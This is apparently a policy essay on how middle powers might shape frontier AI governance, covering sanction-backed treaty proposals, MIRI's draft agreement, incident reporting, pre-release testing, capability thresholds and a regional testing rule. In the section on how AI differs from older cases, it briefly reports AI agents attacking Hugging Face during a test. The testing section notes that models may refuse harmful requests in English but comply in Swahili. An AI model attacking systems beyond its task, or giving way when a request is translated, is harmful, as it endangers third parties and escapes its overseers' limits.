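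### How the treaty would work

Members would accept a system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence, and would press other states to join it. The pressure would increase in steps:

1. Members stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. The treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons contain similar trade rules.
2. If a non-member crosses an agreed red line in its research, all members impose the same penalty together. The penalties run from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and complete economic isolation.
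3. In extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

The treaty would take effect only when its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so a state could sign early without having to confront a superpower almost alone. After that, each new member would increase both the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last holdout would face the rest of the world.

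### Who could reach 20%

In 2025 the world had about 8.2 billion people and produced about $117 trillion, so members would together need about 1.6 billion people and $23 trillion in GDP. The table uses rounded IMF and UN estimates, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Group | States | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and India | 28 | 22% | 23% | Yes |
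| EU and all of Africa | 81 | 20% | 24% | Barely |
| India, Japan, Britain, Canada, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Australia, Türkiye and Indonesia | 10 | 22% | 30% | Yes |
| EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 32 | 30% | 9% | No |

Because of the population test, rich states could not start the treaty by themselves. They would need India or a large part of the developing world, which would give those countries a say over the terms. Kenya, with 0.7% of the world's people, would help more than the size of its economy suggests, while Barbados would add almost nothing to either total.

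India appears in both of the smaller groups that qualify, but its government has defended each country's right to develop its own models. The threshold also measures size without accounting for the chip industry. The first two groups include the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, but the ten-country group does not. Taiwan is in none of them. If only the EU and India joined, the United States and China could still trade with states that produce more than a third of the world's output.

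### The case for expecting it to work

For the treaty to stop the producers, four things have to be true:

- Enough governments believe that superintelligence threatens their countries' survival.
- The penalties would cost the producers more than they expect to gain by continuing.
- Members would stay even if a superpower offered them separate deals.
- The coalition would form before a producer built superintelligence.

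### Whether governments are afraid enough

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. ControlAI (2026) counts more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, is leading a campaign with the group (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). In Canada, several MPs and senators support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, a call for their government to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban.

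These are mostly individual lawmakers, and signing a statement is far easier for them than an embargo would be for their governments. The governments that signed the Nordic Call did not ask for a ban. A guest commentary from the British defence institute RUSI suggests an easier first step, in which Britain would prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then recruit other states. Britain would give up little, since its own companies are not close to building superintelligence.

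The treaty's supporters reply that governments can also fear permanent domination by the United States or China. They argue that a superpower would struggle to buy off a government that expected to lose its independence even in the best case. But the same fear can lead to the opposite policy, as in Forethought's plan, which would have middle powers help the United States beat China.

### Trade losses against the prize

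Roussel and colleagues model a race between two superpowers, each of which can race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a loss of control harms both sides by an amount, C, which can be larger than 1. They put the chance of catastrophe at 15% for a state that races. When leaders think C is high enough, pausing serves their own interests.

The model does not include a coalition, but a simplified version shows what sanctions would have to achieve. In this version, the two states are equally strong, the winner takes everything, and a state that races while the other does not wins nine times in ten. Catastrophe can happen only if the winner raced.

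If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If leaders think a loss of control would be as bad as a safe win would be good, so that C is 1, racing while the other state pauses is worth 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.63. To make pausing the better choice, sanctions would have to reduce the racing state's payoff by more than 0.13, or 13% of the value of a safe win.

If one state is racing, joining the race is worth 27.5% of the prize to the other state, and pausing is worth −3.5%. Sanctions would have to impose a loss of 31% of the prize to make pausing equally attractive.

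| Cost of losing control, compared with the prize | Sanctions needed if the rival has paused | Sanctions needed if the rival is racing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13% of the prize | 31% |
| 1.5 times | 6% | 30% |
| Twice | None | 30% |
| 22 times | None | None |

Suppose American leaders value the prize at $90 trillion, about three years of American output. A coalition embargo that cost the country 2% of its output a year, or $600 billion, would cost $6 trillion over ten years, about 7% of the prize. That would be just enough to stop a government with the fears in the second row if China had already paused, but less than a quarter of what the coalition needed if China were still racing. Trade pressure could therefore persuade a government that was already nearly convinced, but the coalition would have to stop both producers at about the same time.

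Withholding lithography machines might do more, but the Netherlands already keeps its best ones from China. If it also stopped supplying the factories that make American companies' chips, it would slow the United States and help China catch up.

### Separate deals

Leicht is also the treaty's main critic. His essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* praises the proposal's honesty about what coercion would require, but calls it an all-in strategy with no way out and large rewards for members who defect. He thinks it would be "economically suicidal" for middle powers to use their position in the chip industry against the producers, but worries that they may do so anyway if the next few years go badly for them.

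Coalition members would be tempted to defect, because the United States could offer one government chips, threaten another's exports and remind a third that it relies on American protection. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), by the columnist Gideon Rachman, says that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. If India alone left the first group in the table, the remaining members would fall below both thresholds. EU sanctions require the agreement of all 27 members, so the United States might have to win over only one to block them.

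Under the proposal, members would retaliate together so that no single state took all the blame. The proposal concedes that its first version did not deal with bilateral pressure, and suggests very heavy penalties for members who leave. Such penalties might hold a coalition together, but they would make governments more reluctant to join.

Other forms of cooperation require less commitment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, for example, recommends binding, reciprocal public procurement, which would give the members' own AI companies reliable customers. Members would benefit even if the United States ignored them, whereas under the treaty they would bear its burdens for years and gain nothing unless the producers conceded.

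### The time available

According to its proposal, the treaty's success depends on how early states adopt it. Once the leaders of a superpower believe superintelligence is within reach, they may accept almost any temporary economic loss to get it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites forecasters whose median dates for AI automating its own research fall between 2028 and 2033. The nuclear ban treaty took almost four years to go from the start of negotiations to entry into force, though it required its members to give up very little. If the middle powers began talks in January 2027 and moved as fast, their treaty would take effect around the end of 2030.

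If coalition members acted too late for trade pressure to work, their remaining option under the treaty would be to claim self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, and a group of states cannot extend it to a foreign training run by agreement among themselves. Few members could strike a data centre in Texas, and fewer would risk war with a nuclear-armed state. According to the paper, the threat of force has a good chance of slowing the superpowers, but it would not deter them if they did not believe it.

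*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, leaves deterrence to the great powers, which have the means. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarises the paper's forecast that states will stop a rival's project with cyberattacks on its data centres or strikes on its power supply. *Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own.

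### MIRI's alternative

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned for two decades about extinction from AI, also wants to halt work on superintelligence. Its draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, puts the United States and China in charge.

The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, and requires monitoring and approval for runs above 10²². States would move any cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth) into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also restricts research on algorithms, because better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given ability about threefold each year.

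An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. According to MIRI's *Summary*, inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run. Other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could ignore their recommendations. Kenya would have less formal power than developing countries have in the International Seabed Authority, whose Council votes they can jointly block.

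Scher and colleagues' reasoning suggests that states other than the United States and China could not lead a halt, though they do not say so outright. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing a halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps two years. A halt therefore has to include both producers and then everyone else. They expect the two to draw in nearly every other state through their influence and their control of AI technology. Each would also want to check the other with its own inspectors and intelligence services, rather than rely on a third party.

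In a post on partial adoption, MIRI argues that states outside the agreement must be monitored, and that small countries have little money or intelligence capacity to do it. If the largest economies joined first, they could pay for the early monitoring. MIRI also names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants because of their place in the chip supply chain.

MIRI's proposal would use many of the same tools as the middle-power treaty, including import bans, sanctions and, as a last resort, force. But here states with most of the world's chips would be pressuring states with few, which is much more plausible than the reverse. Poorer members would get technical assistance and access to shared computing clusters in return.

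The obvious weakness is that both producers have to want the agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the producers do not yet want it. Their staged plan begins with joint declarations, communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September is a small step of that kind.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Britain's with the Soviet Union in 1941, but acknowledges that the threat from AI is less clear than an invading army. The analogy is also imperfect because many people in Washington and Beijing expect to profit from superintelligence, while nobody in London hoped to profit from a German victory.

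### The seabed precedent

The middle-power treaty would follow the precedent of 1982, when the G77 adopted rules that the mining states disliked and those states licensed their companies through a parallel system. American AI developers could stay outside more easily than the mining companies did, because a training run, unlike a mining site, needs no legal title. The United States also has the start of a parallel system in Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative, which the EU has joined. The United States could offer states outside the treaty chips and models that the coalition could not match.

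The delay after the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention was tolerable because nobody was ready to mine the seabed. One successful superintelligence project outside a treaty would defeat the treaty's purpose. The members could accept weaker terms, such as mandatory testing, as the G77 accepted weaker seabed mining terms in 1994. But an embargo on the United States would be hard to justify for a testing rule.

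### Fear and rivalry among the producers

The most important difference from seabed mining is that some people in the producer states want limits themselves. The mining consortia never asked governments to stop them. But the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies proposed an AI slowdown in September (Atlantic Council, *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity*, 2026). MIRI reports that more than a thousand employees of AI companies have also called for a possible slowdown. In polls that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

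If American leaders came to share that fear, they might want a halt and worry mainly about China. A coalition would then be more useful for reassurance than for punishment. Scher and colleagues mention one form of reassurance, moving important AI infrastructure to third countries that could seize or destroy it if a party withdrew. Norway or Singapore could offer to host it without having to threaten anyone.

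Foreign pressure could also weaken the Americans who favour limits. Leicht reports that safety advocates in the United States often have to deny accusations that they want to import European ideas of government. An embargo by the EU and India would make those accusations much easier to believe.

Rivalry between AI producers could help the coalition if one of them joined it. MIRI has collected statements going back to 2017 in which Chinese officials and prominent figures express willingness to work on global AI governance. A coalition of the EU, India and China would have about 38% of the world's GDP and 40% of its people. China is behind the United States and would lose less by stopping. But it could also use an American pause to catch up, and Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which the leader prefers to pause while the follower races. The United States would probably see the treaty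 as a Chinese attempt to take away its lead, and would press its allies to leave.

The rivalry also makes each producer afraid to stop first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the mere possibility of a sudden leap in AI could set off an arms race. Fear of the technology therefore seems a better basis for limits than fear of the other country, because it gives both producers a reason to stop.

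## Which parts of a frontier AI safety regime could they shape by agreement?

Incident reports and safety tests would burden producers much less than limits on training would, so a coalition has a better chance of getting them by agreement. Its chances also depend on how AI differs from seabed minerals and HIV drugs.

### How AI differs from the older cases

The G77 wanted a share of the mining, and the Africa Group wanted legal protection for obtaining cheap drugs. States that worry about AI safety mainly want producers to show restraint. A health ministry can keep using a compulsory licence without the drug company's consent, but a promise of restraint helps only while the producer keeps it. Restraint also protects every country, including those that did not bargain for it, so each government has a reason to leave the bargaining to others.

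Non-producers have a better claim to be heard on AI than they had on seabed mining. Seabed mining threatened some of them with lower copper prices, whereas a frontier model could harm people in a country where nobody uses it. International law already requires states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously damage other states, although lawyers have had little chance to test how this applies to AI.

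Private firms make frontier models, as they made HIV drugs and mining ships. Governments made nuclear weapons, the technology people most often compare with AI, so they could sign treaties about their own conduct. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that non-state actors have a larger role in AI. Unlike a drug, a model can do harm abroad before it leaves the company's laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which a rule about sales alone would not have prevented.

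Access to AI is easy to withdraw. Anthropic switched off two models on the day of the American order in June, whereas Rwanda kept the drugs that Apotex had shipped. Open-weight models are the exception, because nobody can take back a file that users have downloaded.

Finally, AI changes faster than governments write treaties. The nodules on the Pacific floor did not change between 1967 and 1994, while governments worked out the rules for mining them. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training run would use about 600 times as much compute after four years, roughly the time the nuclear ban treaty took.

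### What each part needs from producers

| Part of the regime | What only producers can supply | What other states can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Records of what the model did | Watch their own networks; require reports as a condition of sale |
| Testing before sale | Access to the unreleased model | Refuse to allow sales without test results |
| Evaluation in local languages | Ordinary customer access, or nothing if the model is open-weight | Nearly all of it |
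| Capability thresholds | Results from the strongest models, and compliance | Set thresholds for their own markets |
| Verification in data centres | Entry to American and Chinese sites | Inspect sites on their own soil |
| Limits on training | The decision not to train | Forbid large runs at home, where there are few |

### Incident reporting

A developer is often the first to know that its model has done harm, and the victim may never find out. Non-producers therefore need the developer's records. Reporting burdens the developer little, apart from embarrassment and possible lawsuits.

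Nuclear accidents are the closest precedent. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to promptly warn any country its fallout might reach. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses this convention as one of its models for AI. Governments agreed within five months partly because every country with reactors was also downwind of another country's. The United States and China are in a similar position, since an AI agent trained in either country could attack a bank in the other.

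The United States may already be collecting some of the information that other countries need. On 9 October 2026 President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A coalition could ask the American government to pass on any report that concerns another country, which is a smaller request than asking it to impose a new duty on its companies.

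Non-producers also have information to trade. A Kenyan bank may notice a new kind of AI-assisted fraud before the developer does, and the developer would want to know. Singapore's senior minister of state for digital development, Tan Kiat How, suggested in a speech that countries with different regulations could still agree on incident reporting, evaluation and communication (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

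### The network of safety institutes

Governments began cooperating on tests in November 2024, when they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and none are from Latin America or the Caribbean. The network, which Britain coordinates, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute, which founded the network according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, has also dropped "safety" from its name.

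Singapore, Japan and Britain led a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and Kenya took part (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The same three countries led a later exercise on AI agents, again with Kenya, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

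Language testing is the part of the regime that non-producers can most easily handle by themselves. Suppose evaluators ask a model 2,000 questions in each of ten languages and get 20,000 answers of about 500 words each. At typical prices for a leading model, the answers would cost a few hundred dollars. Native speakers who spent three minutes on each answer would need 1,000 hours, or 100 hours if software graded the answers and people checked one in ten. A government can afford that, but it also needs graders who know both the language and the subject. For Swahili, such people are easier to find in Nairobi than in San Francisco.

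Developers have a reason to welcome the results. If a model refuses to help with a fraud in English but agrees in Swahili, a criminal anywhere can translate the request, so fixing the weakness protects people well beyond Kenya.

The members met in Seoul in July 2026, shortly after completing their first guide for independent evaluators. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to choose tests, how to get a model to perform at its best and how to check software grading against human judgement. It does not cover deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things. A government worried about cyberattacks needs those tests most. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says further guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

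Singapore's institute has written about how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. System testing suits non-producers because their hospitals and banks build systems on models that other countries trained. A Kenyan clinic's chatbot, for example, combines a foreign model with local instructions, records and staff, and a regulator in Nairobi can inspect all of these except the model.

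### Who gets to test unreleased models

Testing a model before release is much harder to arrange, because the developer has to open it to outsiders. Anthropic's June statement says that Britain's institute and the American government both tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Britain had no right to this access, which leading developers gave voluntarily.

During the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI began to need the American government's approval for the lists of organisations that could use their most restricted models, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

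In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the United States had tested them. An official said this was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Anthropic seems to have complied when it withheld Mythos 5.1. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Two days later Britain and Canada renewed an agreement to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

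Bloomberg calls the British institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. If a request from Washington can cut off its access, Kenya and Singapore can hardly count on theirs. Both have turned to companies. On 12 June, the day of the American order, Singapore signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways to get access to frontier models for safety tests, including tests across languages (Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Microsoft has its own models and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In September, Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research, days after the company named Kenya in a report on threats (Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*).

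These agreements are useful, but the US government can override them. Network members could protect themselves better by agreeing that any institute that tests a model will share its findings with the rest. Kenya, for example, would then get at least a summary of results for a model it could not examine. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that Britain and the United States would also gain from sharing, because common methods would spare their companies from having to meet different demands and make it harder for developers to move to countries with weak rules.

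### Capability thresholds

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, co-led the safety discussions at the UN dialogue in Geneva. She and her co-lead want independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release (Finlay 2026, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*). Most people in the field would accept this in general terms, but deciding where to set the thresholds is difficult.

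Non-producers have their own interest in how the threshold for hacking ability is set. Suppose the threshold is whether a model can break into a well-defended American bank. A model that can't might still break into a county hospital in Kenya that runs ten-year-old software. If only producers set the threshold, they will probably base it on their own networks. A coalition could ask for a second, lower threshold based on typical systems in poorer countries, and supply the test networks itself.

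A treaty would also need a way to keep its thresholds current. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties can tighten the cuts for chemicals already on its lists by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the change binds all parties without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty could put its thresholds in an annex with a similar rule. This would give non-producers a lasting say in the thresholds, so the United States would probably resist it.

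### Verification and limits on training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the inspections of nuclear sites and chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checks states that have no nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to it. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead gives all members the same duties, and international inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared stockpiles. A coalition that wants checks on AI producers should ask for inspections modelled on the chemical convention.

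The two producers would probably want to use their own inspectors, but other states, such as Norway or the Emirates, could let those inspectors try out Belfield's random chip checks at a local data centre. If the checks caught a staged violation without revealing anything about the customers' work, the producers would have less reason to call inspection unworkable.

Limits on training depend almost entirely on producer states. If those states came to want limits, they would need other states to cooperate, because developers could move abroad. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that when one country regulates alone, computing providers and their customers may shift to places with looser rules.

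More places may also become able to host a dangerous training run. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed threefold a year, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would take only about 2×10²⁴ FLOP after five years. A thousand H100s could do that in less than a month at full speed and would cost about $30 million at today's prices. Almost any government could afford them, so producers that had limited their own training would want each of those governments to promise not to allow such a run.

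### Benefits in return for restraint

Nuclear diplomacy is the usual model for securing such promises in exchange for benefits. In his 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, President Eisenhower proposed that an international agency make nuclear material available for peaceful uses. The IAEA followed in 1957 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. Under the treaty's core bargain, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes it, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful technology with states that follow the IAEA's rules.

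Belfield adapts this to AI, with advanced chips as the reward for following the rules. His International AI Agency would promote research and access to AI, and check that members regulate frontier training properly. He thinks the agency could grow out of the network of safety institutes. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists three things producers could offer: resources for developing AI, such as chips and training; access to finished systems; and a share of the money.

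The nuclear bargain fits badly with what most non-producers want from AI. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accepted binding, verified limits, while the nuclear powers made a vague promise to disarm and still have their weapons. Under an AI equivalent, Kenya would promise not to train frontier models, which it cannot do anyway, in return for chips or cloud credits, while American developers would carry on as before.

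In return for refusing to host unapproved training runs, a coalition's members could instead demand incident reports, test results and seats on the body that sets the thresholds. Their promise should become more valuable as training gets cheaper, so they would do well not to trade it away early for a few thousand chips.

Producers and recipients will want different kinds of benefit. Producers will prefer benefits they can withdraw from a country that breaks the rules, such as access to a model over the internet. Recipients will want benefits that cannot be withdrawn, because the threat of withdrawal gives producers leverage over them. The IAEA has partly solved this problem for nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a country that follows the rules can buy if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. An AI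 agency could hold a reserve of computing power, with good open-weight models already installed, on the same terms. These models would lag the frontier, but they would keep a hospital's systems running.

### Objections to the exchange

Wider access may spread the danger that the bargain is meant to reduce. Dennis and colleagues warn that it gives more people the means to misuse AI, and that developers may test less carefully when more of them are competing. Producers could limit the risk by sharing narrow tools, such as those for crop diseases or tax collection, or by offering powerful models only through a service that they monitor.

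Safe forms of access may add little to what people can already buy. In January 2025 OpenAI withheld ChatGPT from only seven UN member states, including China, Russia and Iran, and from parts of Ukraine. People in Kenya and Barbados could use it. They cannot buy a restricted model like Mythos, which could help their banks find security weaknesses before attackers do, but the same ability makes it the riskiest kind of model to share.

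Promised benefits may also fail to arrive, as the G77 found with technology transfer from seabed miners. Dennis and colleagues add that only a handful of rich countries have ever met the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. A government that had built its health service around a promised model would be worse off losing it than never having had it. Producers could also threaten to withdraw access to extract concessions on unrelated subjects.

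Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that competition between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A country that both want as a partner may get a good offer without promising any restraint, while one that neither wants may get nothing, however great its need.

### A regional testing rule

A group of states could start with a rule that needs no treaty with producers. For example, the East African Community, whose eight members include Kenya and DR Congo, could bar the sale of any frontier model in its member states until the developer files safety test results, including tests in Swahili. The Community has about 350 million people and a combined GDP of about $400 billion.

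As in the EU, the developer's choice depends on how the cost compares with its local profit. Assume that:

- a leading developer's annual sales equal 0.01% of GDP in poorer regions, and half of that is profit after the cost of running the models
- the developer releases four models a year
- a light rule accepts tests already done for other governments and adds local-language tests, at $500,000 a model
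- a heavy rule requires a separate full set of tests, at $5 million a model

For the EU, the table keeps the earlier figure of $10 billion in sales.

| Market | Developer's annual profit | Cost of light rule ($2 million) | Cost of heavy rule ($20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean Community | $7 million | 29% of profit | Nearly three times the profit |
| East African Community | $20 million | 10% | All of it |
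| All of Africa | $140 million | 1.4% | 14% |
| EU | $5 billion | 0.04% | 0.4% |

A developer would probably accept the light rule in East Africa but leave under the heavy one. Acting together helps because testing costs the same however many people live in the market. If all 54 African countries imposed separate light rules, a developer would spend $108 million, more than three-quarters of its profit on the continent. One shared rule would cost it $2 million.

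The region would also lose far more from a withdrawal than the developer would. If 10 million East Africans use these models, and each would be willing to pay $50 a year more than they do now, they would lose $500 million a year if every developer left, while each developer would lose $20 million. Since both sides know this, the Community cannot credibly demand anything expensive. But developers compete, and a company that stayed would pick up the customers of those that left.

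The details of the rule can lower the risk further. A three-month wait for approval might cost a developer more than the tests, because users would always be one model behind. The Community could instead require the results two weeks before launch and block a sale only on a few published grounds. It could also apply the rule to government purchases for a year before extending it to everyone. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay suggest that small groups of countries run cross-border trials of AI regulation, as financial regulators already do, and East Africa could be one such group.

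Open-weight models need separate treatment because a developer that gives its model away has no local sales to lose. If the rule led developers to withdraw their paid models, customers might switch to free ones that nobody had tested. The Community would have to put the duty on the bank or phone company that uses an open model, and pay its own laboratory to test the popular ones.

The rule would show whether the models on sale are safe in the languages East Africans speak, and it would give regulators a document to hold a developer to if the results turned out to be false. It would not protect East Africans from a model that a company keeps to itself, or from a criminal who uses a model in Europe.

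The American government might call the rule a trade barrier and threaten retaliation, as it did over drug licences. Kenya could reply that the tests follow the guide from the network of institutes to which both countries belong, and that the guide builds on the American government's own testing guidance.
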